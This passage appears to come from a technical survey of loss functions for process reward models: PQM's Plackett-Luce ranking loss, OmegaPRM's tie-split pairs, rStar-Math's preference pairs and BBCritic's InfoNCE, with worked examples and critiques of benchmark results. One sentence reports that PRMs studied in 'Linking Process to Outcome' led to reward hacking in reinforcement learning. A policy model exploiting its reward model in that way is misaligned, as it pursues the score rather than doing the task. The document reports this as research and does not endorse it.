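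Summing the gaps is a poor way to score a solution because it rewards length. The sum is the log-odds of "every step is correct" against "every step is incorrect", the same lopsided comparison as inverting all labels at once. Gaps of 4, 3 and 1 sum to 8, and one more trivially correct step with a gap of 4 raises the sum to 12. The same step slightly lowers the product of the probabilities σ(*g*), from 0.684 to 0.672. Li and colleagues object to the product because it favours short solutions, and they take its *t*-th root for a solution of *t* steps. But the extra step raises the root from 0.88 to 0.91, so they need a further factor that depends on the number of steps. The minimum probability, which Chi and Wang use, stays at 0.73 when the step is added.

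## Ranking correct steps above incorrect steps within one solution: the Process Q-value Model

Pairing a step with its own inverted label mostly reproduces binary cross-entropy. A ranking loss can add more if it compares different steps, and the most readily available are those in the same solution. In the three-step example, "3x = 15" has label 1 and "x = 6" has label 0, so training could push the first step's score above the second's. But the two steps have different prefixes, so comparing them requires a quantity that applies to both.

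*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) introduces the Process Q-value Model (PQM), a PRM that ranks the steps within a solution by Q-value. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is the expected return after an action. Here, a step's Q-value is *v*, the chance that a language model continuing from that step reaches the right final answer, which is also what soft labels estimate. Instead of estimating Q-values directly, Li and Li work out how those within a solution should be ordered, and train PQM to score the steps in that order. PQM's scores are logits, but the sigmoid is increasing, so converting them to chances doesn't change the order.

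### The derived order

The derivation assumes an ideal language model. After a correct step, the model's next step is much more likely to be correct than incorrect. The model is also more likely to reach the right answer from a correct step than from an incorrect one.

Suppose that after "3x + 6 = 21" this model writes a correct next step 95% of the time. It then reaches x = 5 with probability 0.94 after a correct next step and 0.14 after an incorrect one. The Q-value of "3x + 6 = 21" is therefore 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90. A correct next step raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.94, and an incorrect one cuts it to 0.14. In general, let *r* be the probability that the next step is correct, and *v*₊ and *v*₋ the chances of success after a correct and an incorrect next step. Then

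$$v = r\,v_+ + (1-r)\,v_-, \qquad v_+ - v = (1-r)(v_+ - v_-), \qquad v - v_- = r\,(v_+ - v_-).$$

Both differences are positive if *v*₊ is larger than *v*₋. With *r* close to 1, the rise after a correct step is small and the drop after an incorrect one is large. Extending this argument over a whole solution gives the full order, from lowest to highest:

last incorrect step < … < first incorrect step ≪ the problem itself < first correct step < … < last correct step.

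In the example, "x = 6" should be far below the problem, then come "3x + 6 = 21" and "3x = 15".

The scores of incorrect steps fall because the model sometimes repairs its mistakes, and each further incorrect step is a missed chance to do so. If the model never recovered from an error and never made one after a correct step, every Q-value would equal its step's label, 0 or 1. Li and Li therefore describe ordinary classification as a special case of their framework. The better the model is at continuing from correct steps, the less the Q-values differ from one correct step to the next.

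### Where the order can fail

Besides its two stated assumptions, the derivation assumes that all correct steps at the same point are equally good. The *v*₊ in the equation is an average over all the correct next steps the model might write, but the proof uses it as the value of the particular step in the solution. For example, squaring both sides of "3x + 6 = 21" gives 9x² + 36x + 36 = 441, which is valid but adds a false root and makes the right answer less likely. PQM still ranks this step above "3x + 6 = 21" because it is correct and comes later.

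A harmless slip causes trouble in the other direction. Suppose a solution miscopies the equation as "3x + 6 = 12" but continues correctly with "3x = 15". A human annotator would mark the slip as incorrect, and the order would then put it far below the problem, even though the slip may barely reduce the chance of a correct final answer. Labels from sampled completions are less prone to this error, because the slip is labeled 1 if even one completion recovers.

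Later corrections are harder to handle. After "x = 6", a solution might continue, "Check: 3(6 + 2) = 24, not 21. Dividing again, x = 5." The right answer is now nearly certain. But PQM's training data come from *Math-Shepherd*, which marks every step after the first incorrect one as incorrect. If "x = 6" has label 0, so does its correction, and training pushes both scores down.

Li and Li tested their assumptions using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the ideal model. They sampled 32 completions from each step of 256 solutions, all longer than six steps. The success rate was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after incorrect ones, and the averages at each position mostly followed the derived order. This is good evidence for a large gap between correct and incorrect steps, but weaker evidence for the order among correct steps. PQM imposes that order on every solution, and an average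 can rise while the chance of success falls in many of them.

### The loss, term by term

The loss builds on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two items to a list. The probability that an item comes first is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

Let *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ be the correct steps of a solution in order, and *W* the set of its incorrect steps. The problem itself gets the fixed score *s*₀ = 0 and counts as item *c*₀. The loss is

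$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{s_{c_q}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{s_w+\zeta}}.$$

Each term in the loss is the negative log of the probability that one correct step ranks above the problem, all earlier correct steps and all incorrect steps. The loss adds a constant ζ (zeta) to the score of every incorrect step before the comparison, so a correct step must outscore the incorrect steps by well over ζ before the loss becomes small.

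With ζ = 4 and the scores from the previous section (4 and 3 for the correct steps, 1 for "x = 6"), the incorrect step contributes e⁵ ≈ 148.4 to every denominator.

| Item that should come first | Competitors | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem (score 0) | "x = 6" | 1/149.4 = 0.007 | 5.01 |
| "3x + 6 = 21" (score 4) | the problem, "x = 6" | 54.6/204.0 = 0.268 | 1.32 |
| "3x = 15" (score 3) | the problem, "3x + 6 = 21", "x = 6" | 20.1/224.1 = 0.090 | 2.41 |

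The terms sum to 8.74, and dividing by the number of correct steps, two, gives a loss of 4.37. Scores of 1, 2 and −5, which follow the derived order, would lower the loss to 0.58.

The gradients of PQM's loss differ from those of cross-entropy mainly on the correct steps. The gradient pushing up the score of "3x = 15" has magnitude 0.46 under PQM's loss, compared with 0.047 under cross-entropy. About a quarter of the 0.46 comes from the earlier correct step, which scores higher than "3x = 15" but should score lower. Nearly all the rest comes from "x = 6", whose score is only 2 points lower.

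This formula leaves out the order among incorrect steps. Li and Li also tried a version that includes it, but accuracy fell in most settings. They blame the labels, because steps after the first error are marked incorrect without being checked.

### What the labels contain and what position adds

The labels 1, 1, 0 imply only that each of the two correct steps should score higher than "x = 6". The loss also ranks "3x = 15" above "3x + 6 = 21", but that comparison comes entirely from the positions of the steps. In a solution with no errors, the labels imply no comparisons between steps, and the loss only trains the scores to start above zero and keep rising. A PRM could achieve this by counting steps, so this part of the gradation is the same for every correct solution and can't distinguish a clever step from a clumsy one in the same position.

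Some of the gradation does come from the labels. Consider one-step solutions that the model can't tell apart, of which a share *q* are correct. Leaving aside the division by *n*, the average loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(s)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-s-\zeta).$$

If ζ is 0, this is binary cross-entropy, and the best score satisfies σ(*s*) = *q*. If ζ is positive, the best score still rises with *q* but is lower at every *q*. At *q* = 0.5 it is −ζ/2, so with ζ = 4, a step that is as likely to be correct as not gets a score of −2, and σ(−2) is about 0.12. PQM's scores therefore depend on how often a step is labeled correct, as cross-entropy's do, and also on the step's position. They are not calibrated probabilities of success, although the derivation starts from such probabilities.

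A worked example in the paper shows both the benefit and the problem. For the equation x = √(11 − 2x) + 4, Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a seven-step solution with a sign error in step 4. The two PRMs' scores, as probabilities, were:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (error) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.916 | 0.882 | 0.848 | 0.628 | 0.584 | 0.489 | 0.399 |
| PQM | 0.424 | 0.487 | 0.482 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

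PQM's score drops sharply at the error, whereas the cross-entropy score doesn't fall below 0.5 until two steps later. But with a threshold of 0.5, PQM would also report an error in the correct step 1, so it needs a much lower threshold, as the algebra implies.

Li and Li also criticize cross-entropy because its scores fall over the three correct steps. This is a weak objection. When labels stay at 0 after the first error, a 1 at step 3 means that steps 1 to 3 are all correct, which can't be more likely than steps 1 and 2 both being correct. The falling scores are reasonable estimates of a different quantity, the probability that all steps so far are correct.

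PQM's scores don't always follow its intended order either. In another solution to this equation, every step is correct. The scores rise from −0.25 to 0.16 over the first five steps, but the last step, which should score highest, gets the lowest score, −1.41. The solution still ranks above the three incorrect ones shown with it, because their lowest scores are lower still: −3.64, −6.38 and −6.50. For best-of-N, the large gap between correct and incorrect steps can matter more than the order among correct ones.

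### Results in 2024

Li and Li trained PQM on the *Math-Shepherd* data, starting from Deepseek-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics. They compared it with an outcome reward model, a PRM trained with cross-entropy, and two PRMs trained with squared error. The tests were best-of-N selection on MATH500, the 500 held-out competition problems from MATH, and on GSM-Plus, a set of varied grade-school problems. Three language models wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and a solution's score was its lowest step score. The accuracies on MATH500 with all 128 solutions were:

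| Solutions from | One sample | Outcome reward model | Cross-entropy | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 38.2 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

The paper's headline gain of 11.6 percentage points is the difference between 51.4 and 39.8 in the last row, the most favourable comparison in the table. The same PQM, with ζ = 2, did slightly worse than cross-entropy on the other two models' solutions. With ζ = 4, PQM beat cross-entropy in all three rows, by 2.6, 2.0 and 8.0 points. A single accuracy near 45% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the two smaller gains could be due to chance.

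The cross-entropy PRM was also unusually weak on the Llama solutions. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% with eight candidates to 39.8% with 128. At 128, it was barely better than taking one sample and worse than the outcome reward model. With eight candidates, PQM led it by 4 points. On GSM-Plus, PQM with ζ = 2 beat cross-entropy by 4.3, 3.5 and 1.6 points at 128 candidates, which is stronger evidence of some improvement than the MATH500 results alone.

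PQM also did better than cross-entropy in beam search, a guided search that keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. Its accuracy on MATH500 was 31.6% against 26.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 29.2% against 24.2% with Eurus-7b-sft. The choice of base model mattered even more than the loss. With ζ = 4, PQMs built on six different models scored from 39.4% to 55.0% on the Llama-3-70B solutions. With half the training data, both PQM (32.6%) and cross-entropy (29.0%) chose worse solutions than a single random sample would have given.

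The most informative ablation varies ζ. These runs left out solutions longer than 512 tokens, which removed about 50,000 of 440,000. The MATH500 accuracies with 128 candidates were:

| Solutions from | ζ = 0 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 4 | ζ = 8 | ζ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 36.4 | 43.8 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 39.2 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 28.0 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 46.6 | 50.4 | 48.2 | 46.0 | 39.0 |

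Without ζ, the required lead over incorrect steps, the ranking loss scored 5.6 and 9.0 points lower than cross-entropy on two of the three sets of solutions. Much of PQM's advantage therefore seems to come from ζ, which affects only comparisons that the labels already contain. Every version of the loss in the paper also ranks later correct steps above earlier ones, an order based on position, so the experiments can't show whether this order helps. A run that kept ζ but dropped the order would have settled this.

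### Later tests of the same loss

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, propose a PRM that reads a solution both forwards and backwards. Their ordinary forward-reading baselines happen to provide a useful test of PQM's loss. For three base models, they trained one PRM each with cross-entropy, squared error and PQM's loss with ζ = 4. The *Math-Shepherd* data, the learning rate and the other training settings stayed the same, and the test solutions were those that Li and Li had used. Averaging their MATH500 results over the three sources of solutions and over N from 8 to 128 gives:

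| Base model | Cross-entropy | Squared error | PQM's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-Math-1B | 23.4 | 24.3 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.4 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Deepseek-Math-7B | 32.3 | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Including GSM-Plus, PQM's loss beat cross-entropy in 17 of 18 combinations of base model, test set and source of solutions. This supports the 2024 finding that PQM's loss does better, but not the size of the lead reported then. With Deepseek-Math-7B and 128 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, PQM's loss led by 1.2 points on MATH500, compared with 8.0 points in 2024 for the same ζ.

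Squared error beat PQM's loss in seven of the 18 combinations, including all three on MATH500 with Deepseek-Math-7B. In 2024, squared error on 0/1 labels had done worse than cross-entropy on all three sets of MATH500 solutions at 128 candidates. Both comparisons used the same training corpus and type of base model, so the reversal suggests that training settings can determine which loss performs better. A shared learning rate keeps a comparison simple but may suit one loss better than another.

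On ProcessBench, the losses ranked differently. With the Qwen base model, cross-entropy averaged 28.7 over the four subsets, PQM's loss 23.8 and squared error 21.3. PQM's loss beat cross-entropy only on the grade-school subset, where squared error did best. A threshold of 0.5 would put PQM's loss at a disadvantage here, because with ζ = 4 even a step that is probably correct can have σ(*s*) below 0.5.

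Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid this problem by choosing the threshold with the best F1 on each benchmark. This makes the scores somewhat optimistic, but it does so for every loss. The paper mainly proposes CPMI, a way to label steps with less computation by measuring how much each step raises the probability of the right answer relative to plausible wrong ones. To check that CPMI did not depend on one loss, they trained PRMs with three losses on both CPMI labels and labels estimated from eight sampled completions per step. All the PRMs used the same base model (Qwen3-4B-Base) and the same 80,000 *Math-Shepherd* solutions.

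| Labels | Loss | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH500, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | Cross-entropy | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Sampled completions | Squared error | 31.0 | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| Sampled completions | PQM's loss | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| CPMI | Cross-entropy | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| CPMI | Squared error | 35.5 | 59.9 | 47.2 |
| CPMI | PQM's loss | 35.6 | 56.7 | 46.2 |

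With sampled labels, PQM's loss raised the ProcessBench score by 10.2 points over cross-entropy, giving the best result in the table. It also did best on PRMBench among the PRMs with sampled labels, but all three PRMs with CPMI labels scored at least 11 points higher there. With CPMI labels, PQM's loss gained only 1.0 point over cross-entropy on ProcessBench and lost about 2 points on each of the other tests. Lee and colleagues conclude that the labels matter more than the loss, a fair conclusion for PRMBench. The MATH500 differences between losses are too small to mean much, and they come from ranking solutions by average step score, whereas PQM normally uses the minimum.

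The ProcessBench gain may arise partly because finding the first error means spotting a drop within one solution, and PQM's loss directly trains that comparison. Best-of-N compares different solutions, and the only common reference the loss gives them is the problem's fixed score of zero. Results from *Linking Process to Outcome*, which also re-implements PQM, fit this explanation. PQM did better than an ordinary PRM in some best-of-N comparisons and worse in others, and both led to reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

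*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split between PQM, with ζ = 2, and a cross-entropy classifier trained on the same *Math-Shepherd* data. PQM did better on ProcessBench, scoring 38.1 against the classifier's 27.8 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, and 30.2 against 21.8 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. It did worse in best-of-N on MATH500, averaging 52.0 against 53.8 with the Qwen base model.

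These runs differed in more than the loss. The two PRMs had different output layers and batch sizes, and the best-of-N test used the minimum step score for PQM but the product of step scores for the classifier. Jia and colleagues also tuned PQM's ProcessBench threshold on one of the four subsets, which gave 0.2, but used the classifier's predictions without tuning. PQM's low threshold is roughly what one would expect, since with ζ = 2 a step with even odds gets σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. But the classifier would probably have gained from tuning too, because hard labels from sampled completions mark some incorrect steps as correct, so a threshold above 0.5 should have caught more errors. The 10-point gain in the CPMI comparison, where every loss had a tuned threshold, is therefore better evidence that PQM's loss helps to locate errors when the labels come from sampled completions.

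## Alternative next steps found by search

PQM compares steps that have different prefixes, so it needs a derived order to determine which should score higher. A search tree starts from the problem, adds a step at each branch, and contains several next steps after the same prefix. These steps are simpler to compare because the better one is presumably the one from which a language model reaches the right final answer more often.

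### Turning branches into pairs

Suppose a search has reached "3x + 6 = 21" and tried three next steps, with eight completions from each:

| Next step | Completions that reach x = 5 | Human label | Hard label from completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3x = 15" | 7 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| "x + 2 = 7" | 6 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| "3x = 27" | 1 of 8 | 0 | 1 |

The human labels yield two pairs, with each correct step preferred to "3x = 27". The hard labels from completions yield none, because one lucky completion gave the wrong step a label of 1. The success rates yield three pairs, but the third, "3x = 15" over "x + 2 = 7", depends on a single completion.

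*O1-CODER* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest rule for such pairs, as part of a system for programming problems. The rule prefers whichever of two steps after the same prefix has the higher estimated value, and the PRM trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. This treats 7 correct completions against 6 the same as 7 against 1, although the first comparison is less reliable. If two steps have true success rates of 0.8 and 0.7, eight completions from each put them in the wrong order 22% of the time and tie them another 21%. With true rates of 0.8 and 0.1, the order is wrong only about 0.01% of the time.

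A PRM's developers can make the training target depend on the size of the gap, or keep only pairs with a wide gap.

### OmegaPRM: a target that depends on the gap

OmegaPRM is a search algorithm that Google DeepMind published in June 2024 to label steps more efficiently (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*). It starts from a solution with a wrong final answer and has a language model write eight completions from the midpoint. If any completion reaches the correct answer, the algorithm assumes that the first half is correct and looks for the error in the second half. Otherwise, it looks in the first half. For a 16-step solution, this takes four rounds of completions instead of 16.

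The algorithm keeps the completions, and those from the same prefix usually begin with different next steps. Searching another completion for its first error can therefore add a branch to the tree at that prefix. OmegaPRM favours completions that fail when most others from the same prefix succeed, since these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same computation, it produced 15 million labels, while checking every step of every solution produced 200,000. Luo and colleagues trained on 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels.

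To make a pair, they take two next steps with success rates *p* and *q* and imagine completing each step once. A step wins if its completion succeeds and the other fails, and a tie counts as half a win for each. The first step's chance of winning is therefore

$$p(1-q) + \tfrac12\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac12(1 + p - q).$$

This chance becomes the target in a binary cross-entropy whose logit is the first step's score minus the second's.

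In the example, "3x = 15" gets a target of 0.875 against "3x = 27" but only 0.5625 against "x + 2 = 7". The second comparison is doubtful, so it barely separates the two scores, which is the advantage of this method over labeling one step as better.

No set of scores can fit all three targets. The target for "3x = 15" over "x + 2 = 7" requires a margin of 0.25, and the target for "x + 2 = 7" over "3x = 27" requires 1.47. These add up to 1.72, but the target for "3x = 15" over "3x = 27" requires 1.95. The mismatch comes from splitting the ties. If ties were dropped, the three margins would be 0.85, 3.04 and 3.89, and the first two would add up to the third. Each step's score would then be the log-odds of its success rate plus a number shared by all steps after that prefix. Ordinary cross-entropy on soft labels has the same log-odds as its target, without the shared number. Splitting ties is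 useful in practice because with eight completions many success rates are exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite.

Luo and colleagues treat pairs in which one step has no successes as a separate, straightforward case, apparently because the other step wins outright. If so, one success against none gets a target of 1, higher than the 0.875 for seven successes against one, even though it is less reliable evidence.

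*MedCoast* (2026), a more recent method that ranks alternative reasoning steps for biomedical questions, avoids this jump. It gives each step a value between 0 and 1 that combines the share of correct answers below that step in the tree with how close the nearest correct answer is. It then applies the sigmoid to the difference between two steps' values. If the result serves as the target probability, as the notation suggests, the pairwise loss is lowest when the score difference equals the value difference, so it amounts to a regression on differences.

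### Soft, hard and pairwise training compared

Luo and colleagues trained one PRM with each of three objectives and measured how often each one classified single steps correctly. Soft labels gave 70.1%, pairs 64.2% and hard labels 63.3%. Pairing was therefore only slightly more accurate than hard labels, and clearly less accurate than using the success rates directly as soft labels.

But this test is poorly suited to a pairwise loss. Adding 3 to the scores of all next steps after one prefix leaves every margin unchanged, so training on pairs doesn't set a threshold between correct and incorrect steps. Even when every alternative is wrong, the loss trains the PRM to score the least bad one highest. Luo and colleagues don't explain how they turned pairwise scores into verdicts, and they describe the test set only as small. They also didn't compare the three objectives on choosing among next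 steps, which is what the pairwise loss trains. The result is a reason to prefer soft labels for judging single steps, but it doesn't show which objective ranks alternatives best.

The result also predates ProcessBench, and soft labels had no such advantage over hard labels in the Qwen team's first trial.

OmegaPRM's main results all come from soft labels, so they provide no evidence about pairs. The PRM's contribution is also smaller than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports that Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4%, but a plain majority vote over 64 solutions reached 67.2%, and weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added the last 2.2 points.

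### rStar-Math: keeping only the extremes

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia, 2025) takes the other approach and discards the middle of the value range. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows promising branches, extends them to a final answer and updates the value of every step on the path. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1, and a step's value is the average over its visits. For example, a step that led to three right answers and one wrong one has a value of 0.5.

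These values are noisy because the search makes only 16 passes per problem and tries eight candidates at each step. If a step has an even chance of success and gets four visits, its value has a standard error of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Guan and colleagues argue that they could not run enough searches to reliably rank one correct step above another, and that even experts struggle to do so consistently. The values still separate clearly good steps from clearly bad ones.

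So they use the values only to select pairs. After each prefix, they take the two steps with the highest values and the two with the lowest. The high-value steps must lead to a correct final answer and the low-value steps to an incorrect one. Each high-value step is preferred to each low-value step, which gives four pairs for the Bradley-Terry loss. In the example above, "3x = 15" and "x + 2 = 7" would both be preferred steps, so training would never compare them. For the last step, they compare whole solutions instead, because one prefix rarely leads directly to different final answers. They choose the two correct solutions with the highest average values and the two incorrect solutions with the lowest.

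The resulting process preference model (PPM) limits its scores to between −1 and 1. The paper doesn't discuss the consequences of this limit. Two scores can differ by at most 2, so the Bradley-Terry probability can't exceed σ(2) ≈ 0.88. When the PPM can easily tell the two steps of a pair apart, it minimizes the loss by scoring them 1 and −1. This partly fixes the additive constant that pairwise comparisons otherwise leave undetermined, but it also pushes the scores of easy steps back towards two values. Steps that the model can't confidently place still get intermediate scores.

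### What the rStar-Math ablation supports

Guan and colleagues compared the PPM with a PRM of the same architecture that was trained to predict the search values directly, using squared error. They call this baseline PQM, but it is unrelated to Li and Li's ranking model of the same name. The PPM and the baseline guided the same tree search, whereas an outcome reward model chose among finished solutions.

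| Benchmark | Outcome model, best-of-N | Regression on values | Preference pairs (PPM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 82.6 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Olympiad Bench | 55.1 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| College Math | 55.5 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Gaokao | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

The pairwise loss scored higher than regression on all seven benchmarks, which would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good. The gains are small, though, at 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the largest, on AIME, is one problem out of 30. Regression already gave most of the improvement over the outcome model, and some of that improvement may come from the tree search, which the outcome model didn't use.

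The larger problem is that the two PRMs differed in more than the loss. The PPM trained on the highest- and lowest-value steps after each prefix, while the regression PRM trained on every step of selected solutions, including those with middling values. Dropping doubtful steps could help with any loss. The missing control is a classifier trained with cross-entropy on the PPM's steps, with high-value steps labelled 1 and low-value steps labelled 0. Without it, the ablation supports the combination of selecting and pairing steps, but doesn't show that pairing alone helps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* compares a pairwise and a pointwise loss on identical steps. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, count the rStar-Math ablation in favour of pairing but describe the wider evidence as mixed.

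Pairwise training also still depended on the quality of the values. Guan and colleagues trained a PPM in each of four rounds and tested all four with the same solution-writing model. On MATH, accuracy rose from 75.2% with the first PPM to 84.1% with the second. They attribute the first PPM's weakness to unreliable values, since that round made only eight passes per problem instead of 16. The first round's data also came from a different language model, which may explain part of the difference.

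Selecting pairs has become common in later work. *MASPRM* (2025), which scores the steps of several cooperating language models, keeps at most eight pairs from each search tree. Noisy labels can also be handled without pairs. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) revises training labels that the PRM's own confident predictions contradict, and reports gains of up to 27 points in average F1 over training on the noisy labels.

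### One positive against all negatives at once

Search can produce dozens of alternatives after one prefix, and these can be compared all at once instead of in pairs. *Beyond Binary* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a setting that closely resembles step scoring. Its critic, BBCritic, helps a language model operate a phone by scoring each possible next action. The user's instruction and the current screen serve as the prefix.

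The binary labels come from recorded phone sessions. The action the person took gets a 1, and the other actions on that screen get a 0. For the instruction "Buy a solid black sweater", the best action is to tap "Buy Now". Tapping "Add to Cart" also makes progress, but less directly. The cart icon is related to buying but doesn't help, and "Back" is irrelevant. If the person tapped "Buy Now", the other three all get a 0.

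BBCritic turns the instruction and screen into one vector and each action into another, and measures how closely they point in the same direction. Dividing this similarity by a constant, 0.02, gives the score *s*. Training uses the InfoNCE loss, which is minus the log of the positive action's share among all candidates:

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + \sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

where *s*₊ is the score of the positive and the *s*ₖ are the scores of the negatives. This is the first stage of the Plackett-Luce model that PQM's loss builds on. It picks the top item and leaves the rest unordered.

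Suppose "Buy Now" scores 2, the cart icon 1 and "Back" −1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, so the positive's share is 0.705 and the InfoNCE loss is 0.349. The pairwise loss instead adds −log σ(1) = 0.313 for the cart icon and −log σ(3) = 0.049 for "Back". The sizes of the gradients are similar too:

| Loss | Total | On "Buy Now" (up) | On the cart icon (down) | On "Back" (down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
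| InfoNCE | 0.349 | 0.295 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Sum of two pairs | 0.362 | 0.316 | 0.269 | 0.047 |

### Are pairwise losses strictly weaker?

Sun and colleagues chose InfoNCE partly because they consider pairwise losses "a strictly weaker variant". They argue that a pairwise update uses one negative at a time, whereas InfoNCE weighs all negatives against each other and so emphasizes the hard ones.

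The table already casts doubt on this, because the pairwise loss also pushes much harder on the cart icon than on "Back". With margins *m*₁ and *m*₂, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-m_1} + e^{-m_2}\big), \qquad L_{\text{pairs}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-m_1} + e^{-m_2} + e^{-m_1-m_2}\big).$$

They differ only in the last term. They are identical when there is a single negative, and they stay close with several as long as the positive scores well above the negatives.

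InfoNCE and the pairwise loss differ when negatives outscore the positive. Suppose the positive, "Buy Now", scores 0, while the negatives "Add to Cart" and the cart icon score 3 and 1. InfoNCE pushes the two negatives down with gradients of 0.84 and 0.11, while the pairwise loss uses 0.95 and 0.73. InfoNCE concentrates on the highest-scoring negative, as Sun and colleagues argue, but here that negative is a valid action wrongly labelled 0. Whether this concentration helps depends on how often the highest-scoring negative is actually wrong.

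In the ideal case, both losses also lead to the same scores. Suppose that across many similar screens, people choose action A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. InfoNCE is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares, which puts A's score ahead of B's by log 2 and B's ahead of C's by log 3. In the pairs, A beats B twice as often as it loses to B, and B beats C three times as often as it loses to C, so the best margins are again log 2 and log 3. The scores agree because, in the Plackett-Luce model, adding other options doesn't change the relative odds of choosing one item over another. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls this the model's defining property.

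A loss can still be weaker in that it needs more data. For complete rankings, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves error bounds both for fitting the whole ranking and for splitting it into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reviews research that finds some theoretical advantages to using whole rankings, including greater robustness when preferences are almost certain. In one of those studies, however, splitting the rankings into pairs worked better in practice and took less computation.

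"Strictly weaker" is therefore too strong for the logistic pairwise loss. It fits the hinge loss, Sun and colleagues' example, better because that loss applies an equal gradient to every negative inside its margin. They trained no critic with either loss, so the claim has no direct experimental support.

### How the screen-action critic performed

Sun and colleagues compared InfoNCE with binary cross-entropy on the same data, varying the number of negatives per screen. The success rate is how often the critic's chosen action was correct. The mean gap is the average score of correct actions minus the average score of incorrect ones.

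| Loss | Success rate, 2 negatives | Success rate, 16 negatives | Mean gap, 2 negatives | Mean gap, 16 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 54.4 | 50.8 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| InfoNCE | 65.6 | 66.4 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The lead of 11 to 16 points is far larger than any in the mathematics comparisons, and it supports comparing alternative steps after the same prefix. Increasing the number of negatives from two to 16 added only 0.8 points, so InfoNCE had most of its advantage with just two. This suggests that a pairwise loss would have done nearly as well.

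The cross-entropy result is suspiciously bad, though, because more negatives should lower all of a classifier's scores together, which changes neither their order nor the gap. The scoring may be the cause. If the cross-entropy critic kept the similarity score with its divisor of 0.02, a similarity of only 0.1 gave a logit of 5, and the score had no bias term to shift the decision threshold. That would hurt cross-entropy but not InfoNCE, which is unaffected by adding the same constant to every candidate's score.

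The type of negative examples used to train the critic mattered more than their number. Sun and colleagues trained one version on mistakes that another model made when attempting the tasks, and it chose the right action 66.2% of the time. A version trained on the highest-scoring wrong elements of the screen chose the right action 60.5% of the time.

BBCritic helps models choose better actions. On the high-level tasks of AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone sessions, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 57.9% of steps when working alone and 66.5% when the 3-billion-parameter BBCritic chose among eight samples. In live tests on AndroidWorld, the same critic raised task success from 25.5% to 29.8%, about the same as the best binary critic's 29.4%.

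Sun and colleagues built BBBench to test whether the scores are meaningfully continuous. People sorted 18,192 actions into four levels like those in the sweater example, and the benchmark measures how often a critic scores an action above one from the next level down. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Critic | Best above valid but indirect | Valid but indirect above related but wrong | Related but wrong above irrelevant |
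|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (binary, 7B) | 77.2 | 45.7 | 55.3 |
| BBCritic-3B | 81.0 | 51.2 | 66.1 |
| BBCritic-7B | 78.7 | 52.7 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 77.4 | 59.8 | 75.0 |

BBCritic ranks related mistakes above irrelevant ones although both were labeled 0, so it learned a distinction that its binary labels don't directly encode. But it is close to chance in the middle column, the only one that separates actions that help from actions that don't. Sun and colleagues present their method as a way to solve this confusion. The labels probably explain the failure, because valid but indirect actions were negatives in training whenever the person had done something else, and the loss lowered their scores along with those of real mistakes.

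## Correct and incorrect next steps after the same prefix: PRISM and BioPRM

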